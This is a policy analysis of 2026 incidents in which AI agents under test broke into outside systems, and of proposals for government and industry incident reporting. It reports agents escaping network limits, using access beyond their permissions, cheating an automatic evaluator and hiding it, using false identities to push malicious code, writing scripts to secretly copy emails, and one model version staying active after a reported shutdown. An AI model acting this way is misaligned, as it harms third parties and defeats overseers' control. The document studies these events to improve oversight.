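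Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI hadn't published the instructions it gave the agents. Those instructions would help another company judge whether its own tests carried the same risk. METR has since argued for deeper inquiries that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs. The Decoder reported that METR accepts these could take weeks or months and suggests narrower inquiries first, to establish basic facts quickly.

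Prosecutors can compel a company to disclose more than invited researchers can. Days before the reports came out, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). But prosecutors are seeking to assign liability, and other developers will have noticed that the subpoena followed a disclosure.

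### The Australian Medicare portal

The gap was longer when the affected party was a government. On 18 June OpenAI agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI discovered the access in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. A hearing took up the case in October, more than 100 days after the access.

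Under a 24-hour rule, OpenAI's notice would have been at least nine days late, even if it made the discovery on 31 August, and 39 days late if it made the discovery on 1 August. OpenAI had notified Hugging Face on the same day it linked its agents to that breach, and on 28 July it had publicly promised to keep notifying the owners of affected services.

Hugging Face had already announced a breach when OpenAI worked out its own role, so OpenAI would have found it hard to stay silent. A company that finds an intrusion in its old logs does not face that pressure. It may want to confirm the facts before warning anyone, which is reasonable for a day or two. But an affected health service needs to check its own logs and change passwords, and it can start after a provisional warning. A list of national contact points would at least make clear whom to call.

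The Medicare case is harder for an outside panel than the Hugging Face breach. From 18 June until OpenAI discovered the access in August, the company could not have told a panel about it, however cooperative it was. Only better monitoring by OpenAI or the portal's operator, not a notification rule, could have shortened that part of the delay.

### How the other test incidents became known

Anthropic, Meta and Google also had incidents in their own tests, and the public heard of them from the companies. Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that Anthropic's faulty tests dated back to April, so the public did not hear of the earliest for at least three months. Meta's disclosure also came in the weeks after the Hugging Face breach.

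Disclosures seem to have prompted further disclosures. This is welcome, but it means the number of incidents made public in August is a poor guide to how many happened that month.

Britain's AI Security Institute had its own incident in July, when agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models took actions against real projects and people in 10 of 122 test runs. The maintainer of one software project rejected malicious code that an agent had used false identities to urge him to accept. The institute stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The Indian Express article *Are companies facing a new kind of cybersecurity threat?* reported that the institute published its account on 4 August. OpenAI's monitoring had also worked, raising an alert on 27 June, but OpenAI let the test continue, so the outcome in both cases depended on how staff responded to the alert.

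In September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour and announced a system for publishing such incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. On 18 November OpenAI described an agent that had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient but had never run them. This had happened a few weeks earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Outsiders could not have found this near miss, and OpenAI still decides which cases to publish.

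### The UN Panel's first thematic brief

The UN Panel published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* on 21 September, 62 days after OpenAI's disclosure and 26 days after the August reports. The paper drew on both companies' disclosures, the METR and Redwood investigation, and wider research. The Panel issued it as an "advance unedited version", to be updated later, which let the Panel publish while world leaders were meeting in New York.

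The brief finds that agents got past network restrictions, communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an automatic evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised systems at both companies. No person directed the individual steps.

The Panel's main argument distinguishes two kinds of failure. An AI system can give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or misreads a request, and making it more competent helps. It can also pursue a goal that conflicts with what its users want, which researchers call misalignment. Greater competence makes this second kind of failure worse, because the system gets better at finding loopholes and concealing what it does. The Panel places the Hugging Face breach in the second group and explains how training can produce such goals through reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward in ways its trainers did not intend.

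The Panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It distinguishes what happened in 2026 from what might happen with more capable agents, and it doesn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen. It adds that stopping the 2026 agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones, and that uncertainty is not evidence of safety.

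The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), is less restrained. It calls neglect of basic cybersecurity the "default interpretation" and then says that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling". One breach, in a test with deliberately reduced safeguards, is weak evidence for such a broad claim. UN News, the UN's own news service, still led its report with that claim.

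The Panel draws on aviation, medicine, nuclear power and cybersecurity for incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards, but presents these only as options. Qinghua Lu, a member of the Panel, warned that such practices may not be enough for agents that are harder to monitor. The brief's most useful finding for international monitoring is that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern. The summer's incidents support this finding. OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute each saw agents go beyond the limits of a test, and nobody could compare the cases until all three had published.

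### Engineering failures or misaligned agents

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio, is among those who regard the incidents as engineering failures. Plenty of evidence supports that view. OpenAI gave many agents the same credentials, set some of them impossible tasks, let a test continue after an alert and resumed testing two days after it found a serious compromise. Anthropic mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet, and its models got into other organisations' systems through weak passwords and unprotected access points.

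OpenAI also reran the test under the conditions of its ordinary product. By the company's own measurement, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold, which suggests that ChatGPT users face much less risk than the breach might imply.

Other evidence points to the way developers train the agents. OpenAI found a training run in which agents had increasingly learned to attack their surroundings when their permitted tools did not work, and sometimes received a reward for it. The company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, according to CyberScoop. In the British tests, agents went beyond their task in 8 per cent of runs. That is even harder to blame on a faulty barrier, because the institute had deliberately given them internet access.

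Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, called the breach a major warning shot in a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence. But the investigation she worked on found that the agents seldom seemed motivated to deceive people. They were mostly hiding their cheating from an automatic scorer. The Panel is right that agents concealed their actions, but the transcripts don't support the idea that they were plotting against OpenAI's staff.

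Poor engineering explains how the agents reached Hugging Face, but it does much less to explain why hundreds of them tried to. The cause affects what a useful incident report contains. If a test was badly configured, other developers can read about the fault and correct it in their own tests within days. If training caused the behaviour, the report has to explain which rewards taught it, and that information takes longer to establish and is close to a trade secret.

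### Three instruments applied to the breach

The author worked out the answers in this part as an exercise. WHO and the IAEA designed their instruments for other dangers, and Gomez and colleagues published their escalation criteria before the breach. The author applied each instrument only to the facts that somebody had on the date in question.

Annex 2 of the health regulations requires notification if the answer to at least two of its four questions is yes. The questions can be applied to AI if "restrictions" means that governments might block a product. On 27 June OpenAI knew of no harm to anyone outside the company, and governments were unlikely to restrict a product over an event they hadn't heard about, so the answers on harm and restrictions were no. The event was plainly unusual, which made one yes. Whether it might cross borders depended on what the responders had been told. If they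 knew that agents had reached the internet in May, the answer was yes and OpenAI should have notified. If only the team that noticed this knew about it, there was still just one yes and OpenAI had no duty to notify. By 16 July the public facts supported three yes answers, since a platform with users all over the world had lost credentials to an intruder unlike any it had seen.

INES raters assess defence in depth by counting the safeguards that still worked. The UN Panel's brief, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, lists failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. The remaining safeguard was detection by Hugging Face, the victim. That suggests Level 3, the most a near miss can score. But the breach also did real damage, and INES measures damage in doses, releases and harm to nuclear plant,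 none of which has an equivalent here. Nobody outside OpenAI could have attempted a rating on 16 July, because they did not know whose safeguards to count.

The escalation criteria give the widest range of results. On 27 June the assessors would have discarded the case, because it involved no weapon, stolen weights or severe harm, and OpenAI believed it could stop the test at any time. On 16 July they would have issued an alert, because intruders had come close to software that many developers rely on and other platforms might share the weakness.

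By 20 July OpenAI knew that agents had gained administrator access to part of the cloud infrastructure they were running on. It cut off much of their access that day. On 23 July it reported that the whole model family had been shut down, but on 29 July it found one more version still running. The criteria call for immediate escalation when a developer lacks a confirmed ability to stop a system.

| Instrument | 27 June, with OpenAI's facts | 16 July, with public facts | 20 July, with OpenAI's facts |
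|---|---|---|---|
| Annex 2 questions | Notify only if responders knew of the May internet access | Notify | Notify |
| INES, defence in depth | Level 1 or 2 | No rating possible | Level 3 |
| Escalation criteria | Discard | Alert | Escalate at once |

By mid-July, either set of questions makes it easy to justify telling other governments. In June, when a warning could still have prevented the break-in, only Annex 2 comes close to requiring one, mainly because one of its questions is whether an event is unusual. The on-call staff who would have answered these questions saw no need to stop the test.

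## Incident channels between governments since September 2026

On 25 September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. By mid-November neither government had said publicly which incidents would count, who would respond to a warning or how quickly one had to be sent. About 400 scientists have asked for an international body with a registry of incidents, but the US government opposes global rules for AI.

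### Before the agreement

American and Chinese leaders first discussed an emergency line for AI at a 2023 meeting near San Francisco, and in 2024 they sent officials to Switzerland to work on it. Those talks went badly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegates treated American fears of runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The two governments still reached one agreement in November 2024, to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

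The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing until spring 2026, when the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. In May a senior American official said the White House wanted a channel for AI like those the two countries already had in other sensitive areas, but had not decided its form.

### Two accounts of one agreement

US and Chinese economic officials discussed early warnings in New York before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Both governments then published summaries of the leaders' agreement, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The summaries match closely, each describing a channel for incidents and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits. The White House promised the next round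 of the dialogue "by November 2026", and the Chinese government "in November 2026".

The American and Chinese texts differ mainly in terminology. The American text refers to "super intelligence", or SI, President Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese text keeps "AI". Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reported that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but did not adopt it. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people, and a literal reading would exclude the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Trump uses the term for AI in general, so the difference is probably harmless, but a written procedure for the channel would have to settle it.

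US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest public description of the channel when he spoke to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), he said either government could use the channel to warn the other promptly if its country's models were involved in a serious incident. He also expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of them. He described the channel as one the governments were still establishing.

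In this description, each government reports on its own country's models, which leaves a gap for models anyone can download. If a gang in a third country used a downloaded Chinese model to attack an American bank, the developer would probably have no record of the attack, and the Chinese government would have nothing to report.

### The November meetings

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. In its account of the meeting, China promised greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this agreement does not appear in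 any written statement from the talks.

UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, gave the date of the dialogue's second round, a separate event, as 27 November and said officials were preparing it through the two countries' trade consultations. Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng had chaired the first round in September. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the second round as due that month, but whether it took place is unconfirmed.

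### What is still undefined

A warning system needs a definition of what to report, and experts have suggested different ones. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo said a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

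Suppose an American company's AI agent enters a Chinese hospital's network on Monday and the hospital has to close on Wednesday. Triolo's trigger would produce a warning on Monday, when the hospital could still disconnect its systems, while Chan's would produce one on Wednesday. The earlier trigger would also produce more warnings about harmless intrusions, and each government might wonder why agents from the other country kept entering its networks.

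Nobody has said publicly who would staff each end of the channel. Triolo suggested dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the countries' existing AI safety institutions. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. These suggestions are compatible if the technical staff can reach the leaders quickly. The nuclear Early Notification Convention requires a contact point that can receive warnings at any hour, a provision that would be easy to copy.

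Bessent promised prompt warnings but did not say within how many hours they would come. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the statements also do not specify what should happen after a warning. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who published an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 15 November, argued that without shared criteria and an agreed response, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes his example of AI agents accessing sensitive infrastructure. He thought it unclear how either government would assure the other that such access was not deliberate.

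That assurance is hard to give because a government that had ordered an attack could send the same message as one whose company had made a mistake. The best evidence of an accident would be the agent's logs and instructions, but these may contain trade secrets or reveal how the agent got in. Triolo said the channel's durability would depend on how the two countries protect sensitive information, and Chan suggested starting with technical details that reveal little. A first warning could give only the time, the affected system and the internet addresses the agent used. That would help the victim respond but would not convince a suspicious general that the attack was an accident.

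### What companies don't tell their governments

The two governments also have to know about an incident before they can report it. Lizzi Lee, who studies the Chinese economy at the Asia Society Policy Institute, and AI policy researcher Simon Hedlin argue in an October article, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, that this is the more urgent problem. They say the leading AI companies in both countries do not currently provide the information the channel would need.

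Some US states have reporting laws, but no federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Two bills that would help, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they promise to identify and fix safety problems. However, the accord does not require them to notify a regulator and sets no reporting deadlines.

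The Trump administration has also created a Super Intelligence Force, which was developing ways to report breaches, hacks and other AI incidents to the government when Lee and Hedlin wrote. It is not a regulator, so companies can ignore its recommendations unless Congress or an agency makes them binding. According to Gizmodo, Trump chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead it. Clayton's position should help the force compare a company's account with what intelligence agencies know about foreign hackers, but it may make Chinese officials less willing to share information with the force.

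Even with a duty to report, the US government might struggle to check what companies told it. According to Lee and Hedlin, its main AI testing centre has an annual budget of $15 million, while Britain's AI Security Institute has nearly $90 million. British developers released one notable model in 2025, far fewer than American developers.

In their view, China has the opposite problem. Its government has wide authority over technology companies, and its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, recently began to require security tests, traceable models and protection against loss of control. But several ministries and commissions share the oversight, some of them lack technical skill, and many of the most experienced specialists work at private institutes that cannot demand a company's records. A Chinese official could therefore have the power to request an agent's logs but no colleague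 who can interpret them.

Lee and Hedlin want the US government to make testing compulsory and to give outside auditors a clear mandate and a duty to report. An industry body or a government agency would choose and pay the auditors, so that they wouldn't depend on the companies they check. For China, Lee and Hedlin propose that the Cyberspace Administration set the reporting rules while technical bodies develop and check the tests.

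Triolo agrees that both countries need domestic reporting systems first. The argument is strongest for near misses and for failures inside a company's own network, which no outsider can see. It is weaker when there is a victim, because Chinese network operators must already report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours, whatever the cause. Beijing could therefore learn of an intrusion from the hospital and use the channel to ask Washington about it. However, the public statements describe only warnings and include nothing like the health rule that gives a state 24 hours to answer WHO's questions.

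### A habit of talking

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an article for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, argues that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly. This is sensible advice for a channel that might otherwise go unused for a year. Staff who exchange routine messages learn whether the translation works, whether anyone answers at night and how cautious the other side's language usually is.

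The American and Chinese militaries are a good comparison. Under a 1998 agreement, they meet to reduce the risk of accidents at sea and in the air. Their representatives met in Shanghai in the same week as the Shenzhen summit. Another group, on crisis communication, had met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

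The same talks also show how regular meetings can be interrupted. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* notes that they stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and did not resume until April 2024. Officers had no such meetings for 20 months, when relations were bad and an accident would have been most dangerous.

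The AI dialogue could stop in a similar way, because trade officials run it and the two countries are in a trade dispute. Days before the Shenzhen summit, Washington tightened restrictions on the technology China can buy, and China's commerce ministry threatened to retaliate. The China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) supported the dialogue but accused the United States of contradicting itself by promoting AI cooperation while limiting exports. The governments could protect the incident channel by giving it to technical offices that keep working when ministers cancel a meeting.

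Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship can support. If he is right, a small channel that reliably handles a few kinds of incident would be more useful than an ambitious one that would be suspended in the next dispute.

### Proposals for an international body

A channel between two countries does not help a third, such as Australia, whose Medicare portal an OpenAI agent entered in June. On 13 October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter calling for an international body on advanced AI systems with hacking abilities. Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters story, says the body would set containment standards for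 the whole industry and keep a registry of significant security incidents. The registry would eventually be public.

The scientists also want developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. They consider voluntary promises inadequate and ask organisations that build or test such models to adopt strict containment standards immediately, without waiting for governments to create the body.

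Their registry would cover only hacking, so it would leave out incidents that existing databases include, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice. The narrower scope should make it easier to agree on what to include. Delaying publication could give companies time to fix a flaw before attackers read about it. A registry helps people learn from incidents, but a government whose water supply is under attack also needs someone to phone it.

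UN Secretary-General António Guterres has also called for a new body, and 22 countries issued a declaration in September. Letters, calls and declarations do not oblige anyone to report an incident, so their effect depends on whether governments follow them with an agreement.

The US government is unlikely to join one soon. In Shenzhen, Trump said his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation", which he thought would destroy the technology's potential. That objection applies to the scientists' containment standards, because they would restrict how companies test their models. It is much less convincing against the registry, since a company can report a break-in and keep developing the same model. The administration also accepted the principle of warning a foreign government when it agreed to the channel with China.

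The European Commission objects for a different reason. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters on 9 October that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with the risks from rogue AI systems. Her argument is reasonable within the EU, where developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents and the AI Office can demand documents. But a report to the AI Office does not by itself warn governments in Africa or Asia that use the same software, and those governments have no comparable power over American and Chinese companies.

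On 28 September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the UN should have the central role in governing AI and that China would also keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Governments could agree to report AI accidents even if they disagree about the pace of development. Prominent Chinese experts have rejected American executives' calls to slow down, but one of them, Gong Ke, suggested at a forum in Hong Kong that AI be treated like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*.

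### Three kinds of channel compared

The third kind of channel is an industry exchange such as SAFE, the voluntary system that technology companies proposed in August. The table compares it with the US-China channel and the scientists' proposed body. Much of the table is judgement about untested designs.

| | US-China channel | Proposed international body | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Potentially minutes once a government knows; no published deadline | Depends on rules that governments have yet to write | 72 hours to warn customers of a data exposure; four business days to report to the exchange |
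| Trust | Low, since each side may suspect a cover story | Higher if the staff are neutral, but the US opposes global rules | Members have technical interests in common but also compete |
| Coverage | The two countries that build nearly all the leading models | Any country that joins | Member companies in any country; OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have not joined |
| Public benefit | No promise to publish anything | A registry that eventually becomes public | Shared repairs and a preliminary public report within 30 days, with exceptions |

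### One warning by three routes

Suppose staff at a Californian developer find that an agent they were testing has entered the control network of a water utility in Chengdu, China. The agent has changed nothing, but it got in through a flaw in remote-access software that a utility in Nairobi also uses.

On the bilateral route, the developer might not pass on the warning. No federal law requires it to tell the US government, and California's law may not apply because nobody has been hurt. If the developer does report the intrusion, an American official has to decide whether it is serious enough to mention to the Chinese government. The official might hesitate during a week of trade talks, or because an American spy agency would like to use the same flaw. If the Chinese government is warned, the office that receives the warning still has to get it to the utility through a system in which several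 agencies share responsibility. The Kenyan government receives no warning by this route.

The Chengdu utility may notice the intruder first. Chinese officials would then see an American internet address inside their water system, and the channel would be most useful for asking the US government about it. US officials could answer only if they had some way to make developers check their logs that day.

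The UN Panel could not help during those hours. Before an incident, it could publish a thematic brief defining the main kinds of incident, which the two governments could use without either accepting the other's definitions. Afterwards, it could analyse whatever they released, unless they classed the event as military, which would put it outside the Panel's mandate. Both governments could explain the incident to everyone else at the Global Dialogue, although it does not meet again until May 2027.

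An international body would have the same problem at the start, because the developer or the American government could decide not to report the flaw, and the United States could decline to take part. If the report did arrive, the body could send it to China and Kenya at the same time, and the utility in Nairobi could switch off remote access before anyone used the flaw against it. The body would have to guard its files, since a collection of unrepaired flaws would attract hackers.

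The UN Panel would be more useful here, because it could look for patterns in the registry that no single country could see. Governments could use the Dialogue in May to work out what members should have to report, but any threshold agreed there would still need a treaty or national laws to bind companies.

On the industry route, the developer would report to SAFE by Friday if it were a member. The Chengdu utility is not its customer, so the 72-hour warning to customers would not apply. The exchange's analysts could alert the maker of the remote-access software, and a repair would protect Chengdu and Nairobi even if no government heard about the incident. But the reported deadlines cover customers, the exchange and the public, not foreign governments, so Chinese officials who had found the intruder on Monday would still be waiting for an explanation. The Panel could study any patterns the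 exchange published, and member companies could present them at the Dialogue, but neither UN body could require SAFE to hand over the original report.
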